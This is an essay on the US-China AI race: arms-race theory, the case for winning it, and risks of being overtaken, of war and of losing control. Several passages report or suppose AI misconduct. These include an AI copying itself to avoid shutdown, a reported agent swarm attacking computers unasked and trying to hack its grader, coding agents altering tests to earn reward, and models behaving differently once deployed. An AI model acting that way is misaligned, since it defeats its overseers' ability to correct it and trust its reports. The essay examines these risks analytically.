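# Whether the US-China AI race can be avoided, and what the two countries could compete on instead

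## What the race is said to be about, and why rivals race

The US-China AI race is the contest between the United States and China, and between companies in the two countries, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). In its strongest sense, it means a race to build AI that matches or surpasses people at almost everything. Many American politicians and technology executives believe that whichever country builds such AI first will dominate the other. Critics reply that the race is largely an American idea, or that it endangers both countries whoever wins. Some want an agreement to slow down, while others want the two countries to build the technology together or compete on something safer.

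### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does almost all cognitive work at least as well as people do. One such system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a factory's deliveries, each as well as a good professional. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

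Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. For example, it might need only a week to design a drug that would take the world's chemists decades. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs.

AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, meaning fast, self-reinforcing progress once AI does most AI research. Suppose a system finds a cheaper way to train models. Its makers use the method to train a better system, which finds a further improvement sooner, and so on. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which have their own timelines.

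A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. One example was Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in the spring of 2026. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Which models count as frontier models can change quickly. By June, Ferguson thought that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, might already have caught up.

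Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI. Researchers measure the amount of training by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. Compute is the easiest part of the business to run short of. A company with the money for a new data centre may still have to wait for a power connection or for chips, and nearly all of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

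Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them. An AI told to keep a service running might copy itself to outside computers so that nobody could switch it off. It could do harm without malice. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill.

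### Two races

Ferguson, a historian, distinguishes a race between companies from a race between superpowers. He estimates that about five companies are serious competitors, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models of late 2024 and early 2025 were strong despite American limits on chip sales. Huawei, a Chinese technology group, is trying to build a domestic supply of AI chips.

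The companies compete for customers, investors and a few hundred elite engineers, and the American ones compete mostly with each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies, and that the story of a race for dominance between two countries began as a fiction and in important respects remains one.

Governments are nonetheless heavily involved. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and in January 2026 the US defence secretary announced a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. During the American war with Iran, the military analysed data with a system that drew on Anthropic's Claude model. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" and asks Congress not to create any new body to regulate AI. In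 China, the state-owned Bank of China has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan, and Beijing has told the country's AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States, according to reports listed in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one race may not stop the other. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from competing for the same customers, and a merger of all the American laboratories would not calm Beijing. But each race also intensifies the other. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder, has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Anthropic's Mythos model mattered in both races. Anthropic let more than 50 large organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their software, which Ferguson reads as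 a show of strength to its commercial rivals. Beijing cared mainly that America would have such a model, and China would not, for at least six months.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a build-up in which rivals add weapons largely because the other side is adding them. Ambition can start one, since a state that means to conquer will arm and its neighbours will follow. Fear alone can also start one, through what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, a term that the German scholar John Herz coined in 1950. A state that feels exposed buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the weapons are defensive, so it arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry and buys more, though both may have preferred not to spend the money.

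In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defence, gave the planner's reasoning: "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". Two planners who both follow that rule will each respond to a threat somewhat larger than the real one. McNamara knew this, and in the same speech he warned of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" in which the Soviet Union would respond to a heavy US missile defence by adding enough missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

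The dilemma is worst when defensive weapons look like offensive ones and attackers have the advantage. AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner fix them or break into other systems, and outsiders cannot tell which the owner intends. Ferguson expects attackers to benefit first, because they need only one open flaw, while defenders have to close them all. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and frequently wrong. Whether two frightened states can stop racing depends partly on whether each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, a situation theorists call an assurance game.

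The supposed missile gap of about 1960 is a well-documented case of one rival overestimating the other. In 1957 an American intelligence estimate and several semi-official reports suggested that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961, against perhaps a few dozen American ones. In 1961 it had four. The fear was that a surprise attack would leave the United States too weak to strike back. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap when he ran for the Senate in 1958 and later for president. The journalist Fred Kaplan told this story in *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a public discussion among historians and a former intelligence officer at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library.

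The Soviet leaders knew they were behind. The historian Tim Naftali, drawing on Soviet records, told the same audience that they also feared an American attack. In late 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided that the country was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. He funded missiles that would take years to develop, cut conventional forces, and hid the weakness by boasting that the country was turning out missiles like sausages. The boasts encouraged the Americans to build more, which made his position worse.

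The United States kept buying missiles in large numbers even after it lowered its estimate of the Soviet force. The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the figure that September to between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles (ICBMs). The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the number at about 50. One of his four reasons was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", so he was treating the Soviet bluff as evidence of real missiles. Kennedy asked McNamara why the country still had to buy so many. In Naftali's summary, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a new Soviet programme that put America behind four years later. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in the ground. Kaplan thought this may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, though others say Moscow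 would have built up anyway.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the early estimates of Soviet missiles as "reasonable, although erroneous". A president facing Soviet pressure over Berlin could hardly risk assuming that the Soviets were bluffing, and some feared rivals are as strong as they seem. In 1961 the Americans could settle the argument with satellite photographs of missile sites. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the pictures give little idea of what the models inside can do.

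### How the phrase took hold in Washington

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, announced the goal of making China the world leader in AI by 2030. Some Americans saw this as the start of a new technological competition, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), and research groups began measuring who was ahead. In October 2018 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, told a Communist Party study session to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this as an early example of his battlefield rhetoric. In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had just sent Congress an interim report that tied AI to strategic competition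 with China.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, who opposes US controls on chip exports, traces them to two ideas: that governments can govern AI by governing compute, and that America should exploit its hold on a few "choke point" technologies. In 2021 and 2022, he writes, specialists who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry about China in particular. In the autumn of 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security in a speech, and that October the administration introduced sweeping controls on chip exports.

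The goal of AGI itself entered official advice in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The commission advises Congress on relations with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. They wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence priority rating for the goods the project would need. Their definition of AGI covers systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense. In February 2025, Axios (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China. President Trump was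 proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" by September 2026.

People have objected to talk of an AI race for as long as there has been such talk. In 2017 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though the Cairo Review essay notes that he now firmly advocates winning it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), building on work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that talk of a race does harm even if there is no race, because people who believe they are in one treat precautions as obstacles and stop cooperating with researchers elsewhere.

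Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that machine learning was a set of tools for everything from recognising objects to writing symphonies, and that it was far from clear what "winning" at it would mean. They also expected AI to improve weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. The first point is weaker now that AGI serves as a goal, though a vaguely defined one. The second is still open. AI helped the Pentagon choose targets in Iran, but Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated its importance. Pascal and Hwang also worried that a country which sees AI as an arms race would find it much harder to share data and software with its rival or to work with it on common problems, and this concern has held up better.

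### Where the views divide

The case for racing depends largely on what the winner would gain. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, then coming second would be intolerable. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures open to a nuclear power, and others expect spies to wipe out any lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that haste makes both war and loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its own AI would gain nothing by building it first. Someone who thinks that unlikely will give more weight to the benefits of winning.

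China's intentions matter under either view. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, America may be provoking the contest it fears, but if they are wrong, American restraint could let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that outsiders cannot see Beijing's internal debates and have to rely on public statements and successive drafts of rules.

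An agreement to slow down would also need a way for each government to check that the other was complying, and people who think such checks are impossible see little point in negotiating. The two countries could instead compete on something else, such as using AI across the economy or making it more reliable. This would require less trust than a treaty, as long as the new competition did not lead them back to racing for AGI.

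## The case for winning the race

People who want America to win the race usually argue that powerful AI may give its first owner a decisive advantage, that an authoritarian state must not have that advantage, and that China will not stop building AI if America does. They conclude that America should stay ahead and keep advanced chips from China.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains the advantage by imagining a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". With 100 million geniuses, its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence, and still have 60 million left. He thinks that fighting a country with this AI without comparable AI, or even with AI three years behind, could be like sending medieval swordsmen against Marines from the Second World War.

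An authoritarian government could also turn this power on its own people. Tyrants have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, but a fully automated drone army would carry out an unlawful order that people might refuse. AI could also work out the private details of every citizen's life from widely available data. Amodei fears that this repression could become permanent. A paper by Anthropic on two scenarios for 2028 describes a world in which authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI and use the best models for "automated repression at scale", with the help of American compute. A democracy could misuse the same tools, and Amodei wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

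Advocates tend to assert that China would race whatever America did. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz recounts the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project without citing evidence that Beijing wanted AGI for a decisive advantage. But if coming second means subjugation, even a modest chance that China is racing could justify staying ahead.

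Advocates of winning the race focus on chips because chips are hard to copy. A new training method can be sent in an email, while a factory for advanced chips takes years to build and depends on machines that only a few companies can make. Amodei counts export controls among the main causes of the American lead.

Even someone who accepts all this might not want to race. Mateusz separates four claims: that a decisive kind of AI is possible, that it would be good for America to have it first, that America can build it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing is still the best policy once rivals react. People usually argue about the last claim and take the others for granted. But decisive AI could be possible and still be 40 years away, in which case a crash programme today would do little except alarm China.

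### Aschenbrenner, the White House and Amodei

The argument took its present form in 2024. American executives had warned for years that regulation would help China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the Senate this warning in May 2023. It was often unclear whether they feared Chinese domination or just economic competition. Mateusz credits two essays with spreading the stronger view: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

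Aschenbrenner thought AGI would arrive soon and that the US government would take control of its development by 2028. He wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) quotes these lines to dispute them. It also quotes Aschenbrenner's admission that controlling AI much smarter than people was an unsolved problem and that failure "could easily be catastrophic". Aschenbrenner was optimistic about finding a solution, which his case for racing requires. Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka shared Aschenbrenner's essay in September 2024, two months before the congressional commission published its recommendation.

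The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. These advantages would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. The plan recommends lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

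US officials repeated this theme in 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). In September, Trump insisted that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". He and Xi agreed that month to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

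The administration is less single-minded about the race than its slogans suggest. It has backed some voluntary safety measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is its term for AI in general). It also still lets China buy some second-tier American chips under licence, which Amodei would not allow.

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to win, an approach he called an "entente strategy" in 2024. The coalition would gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. The physicist Max Tegmark has called the resulting contest a suicide race. In the June 2026 version of the strategy, members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also agree on safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI and renounce AI-powered repression. Less democratic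 countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Amodei objects to treating AI as trade policy aimed at spreading one's own technology around the world, which is close to what the Action Plan's export programme does.

In September, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the democracies should slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers without being asked to and had tried to hack into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

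Amodei's plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way. The democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. Training would continue, but developers would spend more time making each model safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

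According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he also says that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead the Chinese projects. With a nine-month lead, they could spend nine months on safety, but if they spent a year, China would be three months ahead. Making safety depend on the size of the lead helps explain why someone so worried about AI wants tighter chip controls. But if the lead is only about six months, as Ferguson mentioned for Mythos, it won't cover the year or two that Amodei wants, and the rest has to come from China slowing down as well.

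In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay, published in November, outlines a law with mandatory testing, audits and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people. He still wants America to talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls.

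By December he sounded more open to a pause. In a post on 6 December, he opposed an American pause without China and said the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, in which democracies would restrain themselves and constrain China with security and export measures, and China would limit its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Anthropic had just announced that it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors.

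Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, endorsed Amodei's September essay, but others thought Amodei had struck the wrong balance. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. By contrast, the Substack essay *America First* raises the possibility that America could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

### A lead as leverage

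A lead may also make talks possible. The country that is ahead can offer, for example, a slower pace or access to its chips, and the country behind has a reason to want limits on the leader. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to increase American leverage.

Bessent wants the United States to keep its lead in AI while holding talks with China. In November he told an audience in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, and he announced a dialogue in which they would exchange methods for testing advanced models. Ten days later, back from a summit in Shenzhen, he said in an interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that competition would not affect the two presidents'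 agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These talks took place while America was ahead, but that doesn't show that the lead caused them. The lead may even hinder more ambitious talks. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. A government that suspects its rival of trying to freeze the gap has a reason to put off serious limits until it catches up. The leading country may not want limits either, as Trump's remark about guardrails suggests. A hotline is easier to agree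 on because it doesn't change the gap.

### Would coming first be decisive?

A modest lead could become decisive if AI began to speed up its own development. Suppose America is six months ahead when its progress becomes ten times faster. In those six months, it would make what used to be five years of progress, more than the three-year gap in Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen. China might speed up too when it reached the same point, but America would have had half a year to use its advantage.

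Many experts take such an acceleration seriously. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the consequences of an intelligence explosion, think AI will likely bring a century's worth of progress in a decade if companies keep scaling it up without an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's own work, though no system can yet design its successor unaided.

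China can deter an attack as long as enough of its nuclear missiles would survive to strike back, so faster research alone would not let America dominate it. Some analysts fear that AI could remove this protection by locating submarines and mobile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stopped every missile. The country leading in AI could then make demands that its rival could not safely refuse.

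Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. A state that feared for its submarines might build decoys or put more missiles on land, and AI could help it hide its weapons. His argument seems persuasive for AI somewhat better than today's, but it is hard to know what a superintelligence could do. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

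Military superiority might not be enough to control another country. Mateusz points to the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all against much weaker opponents. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted all attempts at contact. The island is a poor test, as he partly concedes, because no great power has much to gain by subduing it. The wars are better evidence that governing a hostile country is difficult. But if the American government could disarm China, it could dictate China's foreign policy without having to govern the country.

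A lead might also be too short to use. According to Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line, and AI knowledge leaks and is quickly copied. Spies can steal a model outright. Rivals can also use distillation, training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July 2026 that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap in this way. Advocates of winning see this as a reason for better security. They can add that a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, and that during an intelligence explosion last month's model might already be obsolete.

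Deployment takes time as well. Bauschard points out that a higher benchmark score is not enough to produce drones. A country still has to obtain the minerals, make the parts, train the soldiers and get the drones to the battlefield. China could have worse models and still put AI into more factories and vehicles. Advanced AI might shorten some of these steps, and cyberattacks don't require factories, so the delay would protect a country better against drones than against cyberattacks.

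In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 existed, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander doubts that most technologies have winners. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich but gave no one lasting dominance, and every developed country now has it. Cars and computers spread similarly. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. When America built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy. Alexander expects AI to resemble the bombers unless it starts to improve itself so fast that a country six months behind faces a rival with fusion power and starships.

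A technology can eventually spread everywhere and still do great harm to the countries that get it late. China has steam engines now, but it lacked steam gunboats when Britain attacked it in 1839, and it lost Hong Kong. But Britain had built its industrial lead over decades, and nobody has shown that a lead of a year or two in AI would have a similar effect.

Alexander also accuses some advocates of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone mentions safety and as a world-changing one when someone mentions China. If AI is ordinary, coming second is tolerable. If it can become godlike overnight, the winner will probably lose control of it, because nobody will have time to correct its faults. Amodei takes a position in between. He expects AI to become powerful enough to decide wars within a few years, but slowly enough for careful developers to keep control.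 His view is consistent, but it holds only if AI advances within a fairly narrow range of speeds.

One useful test is how long Chinese companies take to match each new American model. The delay should grow if AI is speeding up its own development, and stay the same or shrink if ideas leak as fast as Alexander expects. The test is imperfect, since the delay could also grow because China is short of chips, and companies may keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic's statements in 2026 support both possibilities. In July the company said Chinese rivals were catching up quickly, and in September Amodei said AI was accelerating.

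Bauschard also suggests asking whether a particular advantage works reliably outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and will last beyond the next release. If Ferguson was right that an American competitor caught up with Mythos within months, its advantage didn't last. Evidence about nuclear deterrents would be harder to get, since a navy that learned to find its rival's submarines would be unlikely to announce it. Governments may have to choose a policy before the evidence is in, and by the time a growing lead is obvious, it could be too late for the country behind.

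### Would safety rules lose the race?

Many people fear that safety rules would make America lose the AI race to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander tries to estimate how much such rules would set America back. He accepts for the sake of argument that America should win, and considers laws such as California's SB 53, which make the largest companies publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

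He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he assumed that a large company would pay $25 million. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and they suggested 1% in all. He added another 1% for the rules that campaigners were likely to ask for next, including outside audits and devices that report where chips are.

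Alexander estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If training became 2% more expensive, an American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger. Assuming every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the added cost would set America back by three to six days.

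By this estimate, other policies matter far more. Selling China advanced chips could cut the tenfold advantage to about twofold. Alexander also worries that rules on the use of AI could discourage adoption, where he thinks China is strongest. A 2024 Colorado law, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Some safety rules might even help America. Security that stops an AI from escaping a data centre also makes it harder for spies to get in, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

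The best reply is that the rules may not stay so cheap. Alexander considers what would happen if his cost estimate were ten times too low and ten such measures were adopted. Training would then cost twice as much, and by the same conversion America would lose roughly four to seven months. He concedes that stricter rules could matter if they arrived just as China solved its chip shortage, which he expects to happen in the 2030s.

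The proposals of 2026 are stricter than the ones he priced. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and his speed limits would slow development on purpose. Their main drawback is delay, which a percentage of the training budget does not capture. If a company produced a new generation of models every two months, a 14-day wait before each release could lengthen the cycle by almost a quarter. The real delay would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older models while they waited. Still, several such waits a year could use up a six-month lead, which $25 million of testing would not do.

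## The case that racing endangers whoever races

Critics of racing argue that it could harm America even if America stayed ahead. They are answering advocates of winning, who worry that America could lose its lead through caution. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: a rival may overtake the country that starts the race, the contest may cause a war, and the winner may lose control of its own AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) made a similar case earlier. Both accept for the sake of argument that powerful AI could bring a decisive advantage, but conclude that racing to build it would still be against a country's own interests.

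### Being overtaken

A race has at most one winner, and it might not be the country that started it. Suppose China is spending modestly on AGI when American leaders declare that whoever builds it first will dominate the other. Chinese leaders who believe this have a strong reason to put more money, chips and engineers into catching up. America then faces a more determined opponent.

An American crash programme could also help China directly. Katzke and Futerman point out that the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Today spies would mainly target a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies had probably reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Only level 5 would keep out a determined, well-resourced state, and they did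 not expect companies to close the gap quickly.

Winning the race would not end the danger, because the loser could still build the same system later. Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gives the example of AI that can disrupt nuclear command systems. If Chinese AI could disrupt America's even a small percentage of the time, America would be in danger, however reliably its own AI could disrupt China's. Adler concludes that the winner would have to contain the loser by keeping it below certain levels of capability, and verify that it had stopped trying. China has the same interest in containing America. A country that won the race would therefore need much the same checks as one that had agreed not to race, but researchers have done little work on how to confirm that a country is not building AGI.

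An advocate of winning could accept most of this and still want to race. If China is going to try hard anyway, slowing down makes America easier to overtake, so the danger of being overtaken counts against racing mainly if Chinese efforts depend on American ones. A winner with a decisive advantage could also forbid China to build a similar system, but trying to forbid a nuclear power to develop AI would risk war, the second danger.

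### Starting a war

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the country behind in the race would have a reason to attack before its rival finished building it. Chinese leaders who expected to lose their ability to retaliate might decide that waiting was riskier than attacking. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China could begin with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that America would not respond with nuclear weapons.

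Katzke and Futerman describe three ways America could avoid this risk, each with a drawback. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no need to race. America might hide its project, but China could watch its construction sites, power use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win the race itself, but then the two countries would be so close that neither could spare time for safety. If the American project leaks, China can keep up, and if security prevents leaks, China has more reason to attack.

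A race could also lead to an unplanned war. AI would speed up fighting and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and they mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Secret cyberattacks could mislead both sides about who was stronger, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military networks. The most likely setting is Taiwan, where both countries already fear a conflict and where AI chips are made.

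Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons to doubt that a country would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country for training a model. But they argue that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if they could see an intelligence explosion under way.

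Katzke and Futerman would add that leaders who take superintelligence seriously enough to race for it should also take it seriously enough to fight over it. But a 10% chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could justify spending billions of dollars, while it would hardly justify bombing a nuclear power. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb. A deliberate attack therefore seems unlikely without much stronger evidence of what the rival was about to build, though a war over Taiwan could start by accident without it.

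### Losing control

Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for behaviour they want, and a capable system may find other ways to earn the reward. For example, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes a test might change the test. Developers can see what a system does but know much less about why. A model that behaves well in training might have goals that lead it to behave differently afterwards, and frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use. Rendall and colleagues add that power and resources help with almost any goal, and that a superintelligence might persuade people not to switch it off.

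Experts disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In a review the same year, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

Racing would probably raise the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a company that would fall behind if it stopped gains little from learning that its model is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman, like Alexander, expect AI to be hardest to control if it improves fast enough to bring a decisive advantage.

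Tegmark draws a bleaker conclusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an attack on Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he calls the AI race a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either finishes and "the only winners will be machines". He thinks people will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. He doesn't believe companies that hint at a secret way to control it, because a company that had one would want to publish it. If that company lost the race, it would much prefer its competitors to keep control of their AI. He wants both countries to set safety standards out of self-interest and build only AI they can control.

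Tegmark and Amodei agree that AI could take over but disagree about whether careful developers can prevent it. Tegmark cannot prove his judgement that a solution is highly unlikely to arrive in time. But he wants developers to carry the burden of proof, as jet engine makers do when regulators ask them for failure rates.

Aschenbrenner, like Amodei, thought that a country could use part of its lead to work on safety, and he argued for racing on that basis. Other advocates add that safety researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede some of this but point out that faster models would not speed up everything safety requires. Legislatures would still need time to debate laws, and governments would need time to agree on how to treat the loser of the race.

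Rendall and colleagues object that the country in the lead may not use its advantage to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would make it much easier for the few people in control of it to carry out a coup, and that a country racing in secret would have little time to design safeguards against one.

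### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can reduce safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

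The first team to build a working AI gets 1, and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives everyone 0, so when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such hostile teams both know that the leader's capability is higher by 0.3. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. The leader would cut its safety in response, the second team would cut further, and so on until the leader's safety had fallen to 0.3. The second team could then overtake only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. So the leader wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

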